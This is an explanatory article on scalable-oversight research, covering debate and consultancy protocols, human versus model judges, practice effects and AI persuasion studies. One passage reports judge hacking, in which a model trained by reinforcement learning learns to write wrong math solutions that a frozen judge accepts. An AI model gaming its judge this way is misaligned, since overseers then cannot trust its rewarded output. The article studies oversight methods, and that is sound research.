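# Human learning and fixed model weights in debate and oversight experiments

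## What these experiments measure, and which participants can change

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot check alone. For example, a developer who wants a model to write good policy reports has to tell it which reports are good, but the model's knowledge of the subject may eventually exceed that of anyone available to grade it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. Most proposals let the supervisor get help from AI systems, including ones the supervisor has no reason to trust. The rules for this help are called a protocol. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a protocol called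 debate, in which two equally capable debaters argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge who knows less than either of them decides between the two. The proposal relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

Researchers can tell whether such a protocol worked only if someone can check the answer, so they choose questions that somebody can answer and keep that person's knowledge from the judge. A common choice is a reading task with questions from QuALITY, a set of hard comprehension questions about long texts, many of them mid-century science fiction stories of several thousand words. The debaters read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and short quotations, which the software certifies as verbatim. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge helps little, and the judge starts with a roughly even chance of choosing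 the right answer.

### One question, judged in two ways

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) prints the full transcript of a session about a story called "The Cool War". The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to two Cubans. Debater A had to argue that he wanted the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and debater B had to argue that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The judge began by giving each answer a 50% probability.

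In the opening statements, A quoted a report that the Cubans had been arrested with a cache of arms and claimed that a fat little Russian had framed them. B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans during the sale that he favoured any disturbance close to the United States. The judge moved to 70% for B, wrongly complaining that A's evidence never mentioned arms. A pointed out the mistake in the next round, and the judge, who seems to have come back to the debate after a week, apologised and moved to 60% for A. A's decisive argument was that the conversation B kept quoting took place before the arrest, and that in between Pashkov had dropped the Cubans' own invoice on the seat of a stolen car. B spent the last turn quoting more of the sale, at the judge's request, and did not contest this argument. The judge finished at 99% for A, which was correct.

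The same question also came up in a consultancy session, the protocol that researchers most often compare with debate. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time. The judge can ask questions but has no second expert to point out omissions. In this session the adviser was assigned the wrong answer, B. Over eleven speeches the judge asked for more quotations, for the first and last 500 characters of the story, and at one point for whatever a dishonest debater would use to support A. The adviser mentioned the arrest, called it a tough sell, and never mentioned the stolen car. The judge ended at 60% for B, correctly suspecting that evidence was missing.

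Michael and colleagues call these transcripts cherry-picked, so the pair illustrates the two protocols but isn't evidence for either. When GPT-4 replaced the experts on the same question, the judge reached the right answer both times, with 65% confidence after a debate the judge called circular and 99% confidence after a consultancy in which the model happened to be arguing for the right answer.

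The usual yardstick is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends up favouring the correct answer. It ignores confidence. The 65% verdict counts for as much as the 99% one, and the 60% verdict for B is simply an error. For consultancy the measure needs one more step, because the result depends so heavily on which side the adviser has. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, run every question both ways and take the mean:

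accuracy in consultancy = ½ × (accuracy when the adviser argues for the correct answer + accuracy when the adviser argues for the incorrect one)

A judge who believes any adviser 90% of the time is right in 90% of consultancies where the adviser argues for the correct answer and 10% of those where the adviser argues for the wrong one. That averages 50%, no better than guessing. The language model that judged consultancies for Khan and colleagues came close to this. It scored 54%, and Julian Michael said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that it believed the adviser about 90% of the time. When people judged, they were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both experiments, by 84% to 74% in New York and by 88% to 78% in the study by Khan and colleagues.

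### Why some studies use people and others use models

People are natural judges because these protocols were originally meant to let people supervise systems more capable than they are, but experiments with human judges are slow. The New York University team collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023, and needed nearly a year to get from the first pilots to final results. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with models weaker than the debaters to cut cost and speed up iteration. This let them cover nine tasks with about five million model calls.

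Besides costing less, model judges can work while training runs. If debate becomes a training method, a great many arguments will have to be judged during training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that developers typically collect human labels in advance, so the labels become less representative of the model's outputs as training changes them. A model can judge the current outputs as they are produced. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, treat an older, weaker model grading its successor as a natural way for AI development to proceed. In that case, the model judge in an experiment is the kind of judge that would be used in practice, rather than a stand-in for a human.

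Results from one kind of judge, human or model, may not hold for the other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed both kinds of judge debates on unfamiliar scientific topics. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Most of the model judges did not improve nearly as much. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These two models started at about twice the human accuracy and had much less room to improve, so the contrast is less clear than the title suggests, but it is still a reason not to generalize from one kind of judge to the other.

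The eventual debaters will be AI systems, but in 2023 the strongest debaters available were skilled people, and an experiment with weak debaters mostly shows what weak debaters do. The New York team wanted the strongest debaters it could find, so it enlisted members of the university's debating team as "a proxy for future, powerful AI systems". It added GPT-4 to the data collection only in July 2023, five months after the human debates had begun, and the model argued poorly. About a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

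Models have improved a great deal since then. Khan and colleagues point out that researchers can control the skill of model debaters. The same model can argue both sides (self-play), so that neither side wins through greater talent. It can also argue at several levels of strength. In best-of-N selection, researchers sample N arguments from the model, and a second model picks the one most likely to persuade. Researchers can't adjust a student debater's effort this way from one day to the next.

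### From the first session to the fiftieth

All of these studies report a single accuracy figure for each protocol, although human participants change over the course of an experiment. Someone who judges fifty debates will probably get better at it, learning for example to ask for the passage around a suspiciously short quotation. Psychologists call a change in performance that comes from repeating a task a practice effect. Debaters also practise, and find out which arguments judges accept. In a small group, the same people meet repeatedly and may come to recognise how a particular colleague writes when assigned the wrong answer. Using such knowledge is called opponent modelling. People also get tired or bored, which lowers accuracy. Inattention can make a judge miss evidence that is on the screen, as when the judge of "The Cool War" overlooked the word "arms" in a quotation.

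A person who has judged one question about a story already knows part of that story when judging the next, so Michael and colleagues let nobody judge two questions on the same story. Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one debate. This removes carry-over (the effect of an earlier session on a later one), but it also means that every judge in the study is a beginner.

A language model's output depends on its weights, the numerical parameters set by training, and on its context, the text it receives as input. A model has fixed weights if those parameters stay the same for the whole study. It can still respond to events within a session because its input includes the growing transcript, so a judge's complaint in round two can affect the model's argument in round three. Once the session ends, nothing carries over to the next one unless somebody puts it into the context. At every turn,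 the GPT-4 debater in New York received the same rules and two worked examples of earlier sessions with their stories, along with the current story and the transcript so far. It therefore started its fiftieth debate in the same state as its first, apart from the new story and question. Its arguments would vary between runs even without learning, since models usually sample their words with some randomness.

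The contrast between human learning and fixed model weights is sharpest when a person works with the same model for a long time. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants answered exam or reading questions by chatting with an unreliable assistant. They could freely change how they questioned it, but they could not retrain it. Each participant worked on all 100 questions in each task, so near the end they had long experience with an assistant that had retained nothing from their earlier exchanges.

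A model's performance changes during a study only if researchers intervene. They can change the in-context information, meaning the instructions, examples, notes or old transcripts they supply as input. The worked examples in GPT-4's prompt came from sessions between people, so they gave the model a little of what the human debaters had learned without changing its weights. Researchers can also keep the same input but change how they select outputs, as in best-of-N. Or they can retrain the model, which is the only one of these methods that changes its weights. They do this by fine-tuning it on examples or by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely.

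| Source of change | Human judge | Human debater | Model judge, fixed weights | Model debater, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Learns what to ask for and what to distrust | Learns which arguments persuade | None | None |
| Knowledge of other participants | Remembers debaters' habits | Remembers opponents' and judges' habits | Only what the context contains | Only what the context contains |
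| Tiredness and boredom | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| New instructions or examples | Can remember them in later sessions | Can remember them in later sessions | Effective while in the context | Effective while in the context |
| Selection of outputs | Rare | Rare | Researchers may average several verdicts | Researchers may keep the best of N arguments |
| Retraining | Does not apply | Does not apply | Possible, but ends the fixed weights | Possible, but ends the fixed weights |

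A participant's accuracy may change even when the participant does not, which the table cannot show. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model with frozen weights judged solutions to mathematics problems while reinforcement learning retrained the model that wrote them. In the version without an opposing critic, the writer's reward kept rising as the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The writer had learned to produce the kind of wrong solution that this judge accepts. This is called judge hacking, which means winning through a judge's systematic errors rather than on the merits of the case.

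If a team runs its debates in spring and its consultancies in summer with largely the same judges, the measured difference in accuracy may partly reflect the judges' extra months of practice, or their weariness with the job, rather than the protocols. The New York team did something similar, as it began collecting debates in February 2023 and developed the consultancy baseline only in June. If skilled human debaters are meant to stand in for future AI systems, it is also unclear how much a person with a few months of practice can reveal about a model that reinforcement learning has trained, over many updates, to persuade one particular judge.

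## How judges improve during a study

Researchers running debate experiments with human judges must decide whether to tell them the correct answer after each session, which psychologists call outcome feedback. Feedback helps judges notice which habits lead to mistakes, so they should improve faster, but the study's average accuracy then mixes early sessions by beginners with later ones by experienced judges. Michael and colleagues gave feedback after every session, while Khan and colleagues gave it only during initial training. Both teams found a ten-point advantage for debate over consultancy, though their judges were prepared differently.

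### Feedback after every session

The 19 participants in New York worked both as debaters and as judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debating team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. When a judge ended a session, the software showed everybody the correct answer. The participants then filled in a form, on which judges explained why they had got the question right or wrong and rated how sound their reasoning looked in retrospect. The team also met regularly to go over sessions that had gone badly. It discussed a story only after everyone had debated or judged it, so that nobody got hints about a question they still had to answer.

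Michael and colleagues explain this choice in a footnote. They wanted to get as close as they practically could to the game's Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, but they could collect only a limited amount of data. The equilibrium matters because the theoretical argument for debate is about skilled play. The honest side is supposed to win if both debaters argue as well as they can and the judge responds sensibly. A judge who falls for an elementary trick in the first week provides little evidence about that claim, and feedback helps judges learn to spot such tricks quickly. It is hard to say how close the participants came to equilibrium. The 413 sessions average about 22 per judge, and the team concedes that its debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

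Participants earned an hourly wage whatever their results, so the incentive to judge well came from a leaderboard. It ranked judges by their average score under this rule:

judge's score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

Here p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer at the end, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue to another round. Before the length penalty, a judge who ends at 50% scores −1, and a judge who ends at 99% scores −0.01 if right and −6.64 if wrong. Under a logarithmic rule, judges get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The length penalty is mild. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure expects a score of −0.47, while one who is 92% sure expects −0.40. For a judge at 90%, another round is therefore worth the 0.05 penalty even if it adds only two percentage points of confidence.

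| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Mean score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Consultancy with a human adviser | 96 | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Calibration error is the average gap between how sure judges said they were and how often they were right, so lower is better. The difference in accuracy between the two human conditions is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Accuracy in the two GPT-4 conditions lies in between, and the team found no significant difference from either human condition. Human advisers who had to argue for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

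The mean scores are worse than the accuracies suggest. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. In three of the four conditions the judges averaged below −1, even though they favoured the right answer in at least 74% of sessions. The length penalty explains part of this, but human consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so the penalty can't have lowered their mean score by much more than 0.2, and without it that mean would still be below −1. A judge who was right 74% of the time and said "74%" in every session would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. The judges lost the rest through confident mistakes, so they could have improved their scores a good deal without getting any more questions right.

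### Practice first, then a test

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through the annotation company Pareto, trained them, and kept 21, chosen by how well they agreed with one another and how good their written explanations were. The researchers avoided selecting on accuracy because they wanted a procedure that would also work where nobody knows the answers. From 9 November 2023 the judges went through seven batches of questions in five weeks, while the researchers tried different models, prompts and word limits. This phase produced 2,362 judgements. The test began on 20 December, with 47 new questions for each judge, and produced 953 judgements over four weeks. The judges got no feedback after their initial training, in order "to reduce learning effects".

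In some test sessions the judges read a finished transcript, and in others they could comment between rounds. Their accuracy in debates was 88% either way. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clearly significant when judges only read (p = 0.001) and barely significant when they took part (p = 0.048). In a separate batch, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

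Withholding feedback doesn't stop people from learning. If the 21 judges shared the work evenly, each had made about 112 judgements before the test began, roughly five times as many as a New York judge made in the entire study. So the team that tried to limit learning effects tested the more practised judges. Practice without answers can still teach someone how the transcripts work and which quotations to check more carefully. A debate also provides some feedback, since a judge who has just believed a misleading quotation may see the other debater expose it in the next round. But judges can't learn this way how often their final verdicts are wrong.

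### Looking for a learning curve

Michael and colleagues report accuracy by condition but not by session number. They probably had too little data for a useful learning curve, since the 154 debates between people average about eight per judge. A comparison of the first 77 debates with the last 77 would have had a standard error of about six percentage points, so judges would have had to improve by roughly twelve points for the team to be confident that they had improved.

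The team checked whether the difference between debate and consultancy could have come from using somewhat different judges in the two conditions. They fitted a statistical model that estimates each judge's skill in each condition, and the difference remained (p = 0.0487). But the model treats each judge's skill as constant throughout the study, so it can correct for a strong judge doing more of the debates but not for the same judge being better in July than in March.

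The paper by Khan and colleagues has no learning curve, but it does break down judges' accuracy by batch. Judges who read finished debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time in every batch with GPT-4 debaters, from the first practice batch to the test. The models, prompts and questions changed between batches, so judges could easily have improved by a few points without it showing in these figures. But people with unlimited time to read the stories themselves reached 89% on a broader set of hard questions from the same source, so judges who began at 86% or better probably had little left to learn about reading debates, at least on questions of this kind.

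Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) did include accuracy by task order in an earlier experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 194 workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In each task, a worker had 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 words. One condition provided only the story. A second added short excerpts that a professional writer had picked to support each answer, and a third added both the excerpts and a written argument for each side. The writers never replied to each other, so this was debate only in a limited sense. Workers earned 15 cents per task plus 40 cents for a correct answer, and saw immediately whether they had been right. The excerpts made them more accurate, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

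Parrish and colleagues plotted accuracy over time for workers who had done at least 50 tasks in a condition. Accuracy rose by about four percentage points between the first ten tasks and the last ten, and most of the increase came after the first 20. The rise was similar in all three conditions, even for workers who had no arguments to weigh, which suggests that people mainly got better at searching a story under time pressure. The researchers themselves suggest that workers either got used to the format or found a moderately effective strategy. All workers received feedback, so the effect of feedback can't be separated from that of practice.

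In a survey of 91 of the workers, 21 said they ignored the arguments, either from the beginning or after finding them too misleading, and 51 said they used them. The two groups were about equally accurate. Feedback had apparently taught some workers to distrust the arguments in general, which neither helped nor hurt their accuracy.

Four points is about the size of the effects the experiment was designed to detect. On the largest group of questions, accuracy was 68% with the story alone, 73% with excerpts, and 72% with excerpts and arguments. If all the workers had done one condition first and another later, practice alone could have produced a difference of this size. The researchers avoided this problem by rotating workers through the conditions in a random, balanced order.

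It is unclear how far this curve applies to other studies. A New York judge who completed 22 sessions would have barely reached the point where the crowdworkers began to improve. But a session of several rounds, followed by the answer and a form about their own reasoning, should teach a judge far more than 90 seconds of skimming.

### Confidence can change without much change in accuracy

The sequel, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and let judges abstain. The researchers hired 32 judges through the freelancing site Upwork, ran a pilot, and kept the 16 who did best. Selecting judges this way raises average accuracy even if nobody learns anything, though usually by less than the pilot scores suggest, because some of the top scorers were lucky. In the main task, judges had access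 to the story and up to five minutes for each judgement. They answered on a seven-point scale from confidence in one answer to confidence in the other, and the midpoint meant abstaining.

At first the researchers set the incentives so that answering was worthwhile for anyone at least 60% sure. Judges turned out to be more confident than expected. After surveying them, the researchers raised the threshold to 75%, told the judges about the change, and reminded them that it was far better to abstain than to be wrong. These were the results for judges who had read both the arguments and the counter-arguments:

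| | Threshold of 60% | Threshold of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.2% | 64.7% |
| Incorrect | 20.7% | 13.3% |
| Abstained | 7.1% | 22.0% |
| Correct, leaving out abstentions | 78% | 83% |

Judges used the confidence scale differently under the two thresholds, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers left out abstentions, they found no significant effect on accuracy. New instructions and incentives quickly made the judges more cautious, but there is little evidence that they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also had more experience by the time the threshold changed, so practice may partly explain their increased caution. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from the arguments under either threshold.

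In principle, the New York judges had nearly ideal conditions for learning calibration, which means matching confidence to accuracy. They reported probabilities, learned the answer every time, and could see on a chart what they would score if either answer proved correct. Yet when they were at least 95% sure after a debate between people, they were right only 88% of the time. One explanation is that people need many debates to learn calibration from their own mistakes. A judge who is right 88% of the time is wrong about once in eight debates, rather than the once in twenty that 95% confidence implies. With about eight debates each, most judges would have seen one such mistake or none, and could reasonably have blamed bad luck.

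In debates, by contrast, Khan and colleagues' judges were right more often than their stated confidence implied. When the researchers dropped all verdicts below 75% confidence from the debates that judges only read, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those rose to 94%. The difference in calibration can't be attributed to the extra practice, because the interface capped reported confidence at 95%, which prevented the most extreme overconfidence, and the two experiments differ in too many other respects for a direct comparison.

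### Learning what to ask, and when to stop

A judge who can question the participants may also get better at questioning. When the New York team started its regular feedback meetings, the participants already had experience with debates between people, so they spent most of the meetings on consultancy and on GPT-4, for which they worked out some separate tactics. For consultancy, the advice to judges was to demand a lot of evidence and to name the exact quotations they wanted the adviser to expand. Judges could also ask about parts of the story the adviser hadn't mentioned, even parts chosen at random. They could also make up a plausible argument for the other answer and put it to the adviser, because an adviser who tries hard to disprove it is more likely to get caught in a lie.

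The team's meetings and list of tactics may not have helped judges much. The judge in the consultancy about "The Cool War" used one of the listed tactics, asking for quotations from the beginning and end of the story, but still ended up favouring the wrong answer. Advisers also attended the meetings, where they learned that a dishonest adviser could claim the story contained no evidence for the other side, or put a suspicious judge at ease by appearing to cooperate. If judges and advisers both improve, judge accuracy may stay the same.

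The mistakes in both studies suggest that questioning matters much more in consultancy than in debate. In New York, 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies involved a judge who couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of theirs. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to bring up that evidence without being asked, which may be why it made no difference whether judges could comment on debates or only read them. A study with novice judges may therefore underestimate how well consultancy works with experienced questioners. Even Khan and colleagues' test may understate what good questioning can achieve, since judges only read finished transcripts in five of the seven practice batches.

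New York judges also had to learn when to stop. A quarter of the mistaken verdicts in debates between people came after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the session, so nobody could respond to the new reasoning. The scoring rule gave judges a good reason to continue, but Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of another round put them off. They suggest making judges wait for one more round. Khan and colleagues fixed every session at three rounds, so their judges never had to learn when to stop. Some of the skill that judges gain from feedback in one study may therefore be unnecessary under another study's rules.

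### Voting against exposed liars

In the original 2018 debate proposal, judges automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because even an honest debater can misread a story and say something false. They asked judges only to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. The judges still tended to vote heavily against anyone caught in an obvious lie, which the researchers describe as a norm that formed among the participants without instruction.

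The norm of punishing false statements makes sense as long as the debater with the wrong answer has more to gain from lying, but it can also lead to wrong verdicts. In 8% of the mistaken verdicts in debates between people (about two sessions), the debater with the correct answer had been caught saying something false. In at least one case, the debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. Judges who punish every false statement will get these cases wrong, but forgiving too much makes them easy to deceive. How strict judges should be depends on how careful the debaters are, which judges can only learn by watching them.

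If a debater doesn't answer a damaging argument, a judge who expects debaters to be competent can treat the argument as unanswerable, but a judge who has seen them overlook obvious points can't. Two judges with different experience could therefore read the same transcript and reasonably reach different verdicts.

It is less clear that the judges learned the norm during the study. The paper doesn't report whether they voted against exposed liars more often as the study went on. Twelve of the 19 participants came from a debating team and may well have already had firm views about what should happen to a debater caught misrepresenting the evidence.

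### Two perfect records

The two best judges in New York got all 36 of their debates between people right, and every judge in the top half reached at least 90%. Both of the judges with perfect scores, one of them Julian Michael, were among the paper's authors. The authors had been the participants in the first pilots, in autumn 2022, so they had more experience than most of the students. They had also designed the protocol, knew which mistakes to look out for, and had more reason than anyone else to take the task seriously. The two judges may also just have been good at it. The data can't separate these explanations, so the perfect scores don't prove what an experienced judge can achieve.

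Luck probably contributed as well. A pair of judges who were right 95% of the time would get 36 debates in a row right with a probability of about 16%, and these two stand out only because they had the best results. The team estimates that faulty or ambiguous questions limit accuracy to about 92.5%, although it says the true limit could be higher. By subtraction, the other judges were right in about 80% of the remaining 118 debates. (Leaving out the two best judges after seeing the results would lower any average, so 80% isn't a fairer figure than 84%. It does show how much two people can matter in a study of this size.)

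### Novices, trained judges and the average of both

The 84% accuracy from the New York study is an average over people who were still learning, although the researchers' stated aim was to approach skilled play. If the judges improved, the average understates their accuracy by August and overstates it in February. The 88% that Khan and colleagues report is an estimate for selected judges who had a lot of practice and were no longer told whether their judgments were right. Carro and colleagues tested a third group, beginners. The three studies also used different debaters and questions, so their results can't be treated as points on a single learning curve.

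Which of these figures matters depends on what the protocol is for. A company that used human judges to supervise its models would presumably train them, so the performance of beginners would matter less. But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may not be available when people use debate in practice, and nobody can tell judges whether they were right if nobody knows the answer. Judges would have to practise on questions with known answers and then move on to questions without them. The test by Khan and colleagues comes closer to that situation, although their judges practised and took the test on the same type of question. Neither experiment shows whether learning to assess arguments about science fiction stories makes a judge better at assessing arguments about, say, a disputed medical trial.

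## What practice does for human debaters

Debaters may also get better during a study. Judges should be right more often if the debater with the correct answer learns to use evidence well, and less often if the debater with the wrong answer learns to mislead them. The New York participants argued for the correct answer in some debates and the incorrect one in others, so practice could have raised or lowered the study's 84% accuracy.

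### Missed evidence and missed lies

Michael and colleagues labelled the mistakes in the debates between people that ended in a wrong verdict, of which there were about 24. In 46% of these debates, the debater with the correct answer didn't present important evidence when the judge needed it. In 21%, that debater failed to respond to the other side. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument for the correct answer. A debate could have more than one label.

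The undergraduate debaters all had at least a year of competitive debating experience. They saw the judge's probability after every round, so they could tell whether a speech had worked. Their scores followed the judges' logarithmic rule, applied to their own answer and without the length penalty. Separate leaderboards ranked them for arguing correct and incorrect answers. Even so, judges rated human debaters at only 2.5 out of 5 on average, both for engaging with their opponents and for the quality of their evidence. One reason may be that they had few chances to practise this kind of debate. With two debaters in each, 154 debates shared among 19 people comes to about 16 per person, or eight on each side.

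The 46% figure covers only honest debaters' mistakes, so it doesn't establish that more practice would make debate more accurate. Anyone who has the story can spot evidence that an honest debater overlooked. To spot a dishonest debater's missed opportunity, the researchers would have to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the opponent would have exposed it. These missed opportunities would also occur mostly in debates that the judge got right, and the error analysis leaves those debates out. Michael and colleagues think their debaters may also have given up too easily when defending wrong answers, and suspect that finding the strongest dishonest strategies may only be practical with AI debaters trained to win.

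The consultancy sessions suggest that more skilled advisers are more convincing whichever answer they argue for, and that the difference is larger for wrong answers. When arguing for the wrong answer, GPT-4 deceived judges 13% of the time and human advisers did so 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for the correct answer, judges accepted it 74% of the time. For human advisers, the figure is probably around 88%, assuming they argued for each answer equally often. This isn't a clean comparison of skill levels, because GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it an unusually poor liar.

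### Eight hours with the AI that had beaten them

The fullest test of practice comes from an experiment on persuasion, which had no judges or opposing debaters. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and commercial AI models change political attitudes. Members of the public rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI who argued for the proposal, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers measured how far each group of persuaders moved people's ratings compared with this control group.

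| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Practice conversations | Attitude shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | None | 4.7 points |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 4 days' notice | About 13 | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice | None | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | About 5 | 8.3 points |
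| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 6 weeks' notice, about 16 paid hours | About 25 | 9.7 points |

The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. On average they had competed for almost nine years. They voted to use the proposals they expected to argue best. All the groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. The debaters still did not outperform the AI models, which moved attitudes by 13.9 points on average over the first two studies.

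Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI and read the instructions it had followed. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's attitude, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point they picked in an old transcript. Until then, no persuader in the project had received feedback on how persuasive they were. After the coaching, the debaters argued for the same proposals again, for the same incentives.

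Coaching made the debaters' messages 19% longer and increased the number of checkable claims they made per conversation by 54%. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the data are compatible with no improvement. (The averages in the table differ by 1.4 points, probably because the paper pools the studies differently for different estimates.) No debaters came back without coaching, so some of this gain may come from the twenty or so conversations each debater had already held in the first study.

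It would be wrong to read this as proof that coaching doesn't work. With an interval this wide, the study could have reliably detected only a gain of about two points. A smaller gain is what the debaters' new habits should have produced. Across the groups in the first two studies, persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of checkable claims per conversation. On the reported figures, debaters made about three such claims before coaching, while the AI made about 37. A line through these two points gives a rough prediction for 54% more claims:

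expected gain = (13.9 − 8.3) ÷ ln(37 ÷ 3) × ln(1.54) ≈ 1.0 point

So the coached debaters may have learned the right lesson and gained about as much from it as could be expected, but they couldn't apply it as extensively as the AI did. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The chat software also disabled copying and pasting and didn't let people type while they waited for a reply, so they could use their research only as fast as they could type it.

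The AI's lead over the debaters shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. This 1.9-point drop is nearly twice the debaters' own improvement, so about half of it must have come from a weaker result for the AI in the second study. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of human messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The AI still made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters by the same calculation, but was no more persuasive, so the number of claims can't fully explain its lead.

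Hackenburg and colleagues also checked for fatigue, because people often held several conversations back to back. They found that persuaders did not become less effective as they went on. This leaves open whether anybody improved, since persuaders may have stayed the same, improved slowly, or learned just enough to make up for getting tired.

### Practice or selection

Before the main experiment, 1,154 laypeople recruited through Prolific took part in a three-week persuasion tournament with four rounds. The best performers in each round advanced. The researchers invited about the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 of them took part. These 87 moved attitudes by 2.5 points more than random laypeople did. They had held about 13 practice conversations, but they had also been selected for their performance, earned twice the hourly pay and competed for much larger prizes.

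The more people really differ in persuasiveness, the more of the 2.5 points selection alone could explain. In a normal distribution, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points between persuaders within a group, averaged over groups. With that spread, perfect selection would add 1.2 points, leaving more than half of the difference for practice and incentives. But the paper also gives a probability of 0.09% that a new member of the selected group would beat the AI, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. Perfect selection would then add more than 3 points, and practice need not have contributed anything. Real selection would add less in both cases, because a dozen conversations can't reliably identify the best persuaders. Luck in the tournament doesn't inflate the 7.2 points, which come from new conversations.

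An experiment could separate the effects of practice and selection by giving some randomly chosen laypeople the same 13 conversations without eliminating anybody. The tournament is also weak evidence about what practice can do, because entrants learned only whether they had advanced, not which of their conversations had gone well.

Comparing people with different amounts of experience has the same problem. The elite debaters were only about one point ahead of the selected laypeople, despite years of competition, paid research and a choice of topics. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but did about as well as laypeople with 13. Canvassers presumably get most of their practice in speech, and raising money is a different task from arguing about pensions. But they also lost to the AI at fundraising for Save the Children, a charity for which their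 firm's team had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and the AI increased donations by 17 pence over the control group, compared with 6 pence for the canvassers.

The coaching study comes closest to measuring the effect of practice alone because it tested the same people before and after, although 13 of the 56 debaters didn't return. But the debaters were champions who had already practised arguing for years. Beginners usually have more to gain, so the champions' small improvement is weak evidence of how much a student debater might improve over sixteen sessions in New York.

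### Persuasion and judge accuracy

These experiments measured attitudes towards political proposals, a matter on which there is no agreed correct answer. A persuader who moves someone by ten points has done well by this measure whether the arguments were accurate or misleading. The accuracy of the AI models' claims varied widely. A debate judge hears both sides and is looking for the correct answer, so if both debaters learned to be one point more persuasive, judges might be no more or less accurate.

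Debate protocols also remove much of the advantage that people couldn't learn to match. In New York, both debaters had 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 could be quotations, and they could take hours or days to write each turn. Debaters had little room to make many more claims, so they had to improve by choosing better ones. The version of the AI that wrote short, slow messages is therefore the more relevant comparison for debate. It tied with the coached debaters, which suggests that trained people can still argue about as well as these models under equal limits, although this evidence comes only from conversations without an opponent.

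### When debaters look for ways to break the rules

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI used debates between people to improve the rules of debate. The team included Beth Barnes as well as Christiano and Irving, two of the three researchers who had proposed the protocol. Barnes later told Filan (2021) in an interview that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what they did. People who knew physics debated short, tricky problems in front of judges who didn't. One problem was whether the water around an ice cube with a large air bubble in it rises, falls or stays level when the ice melts.

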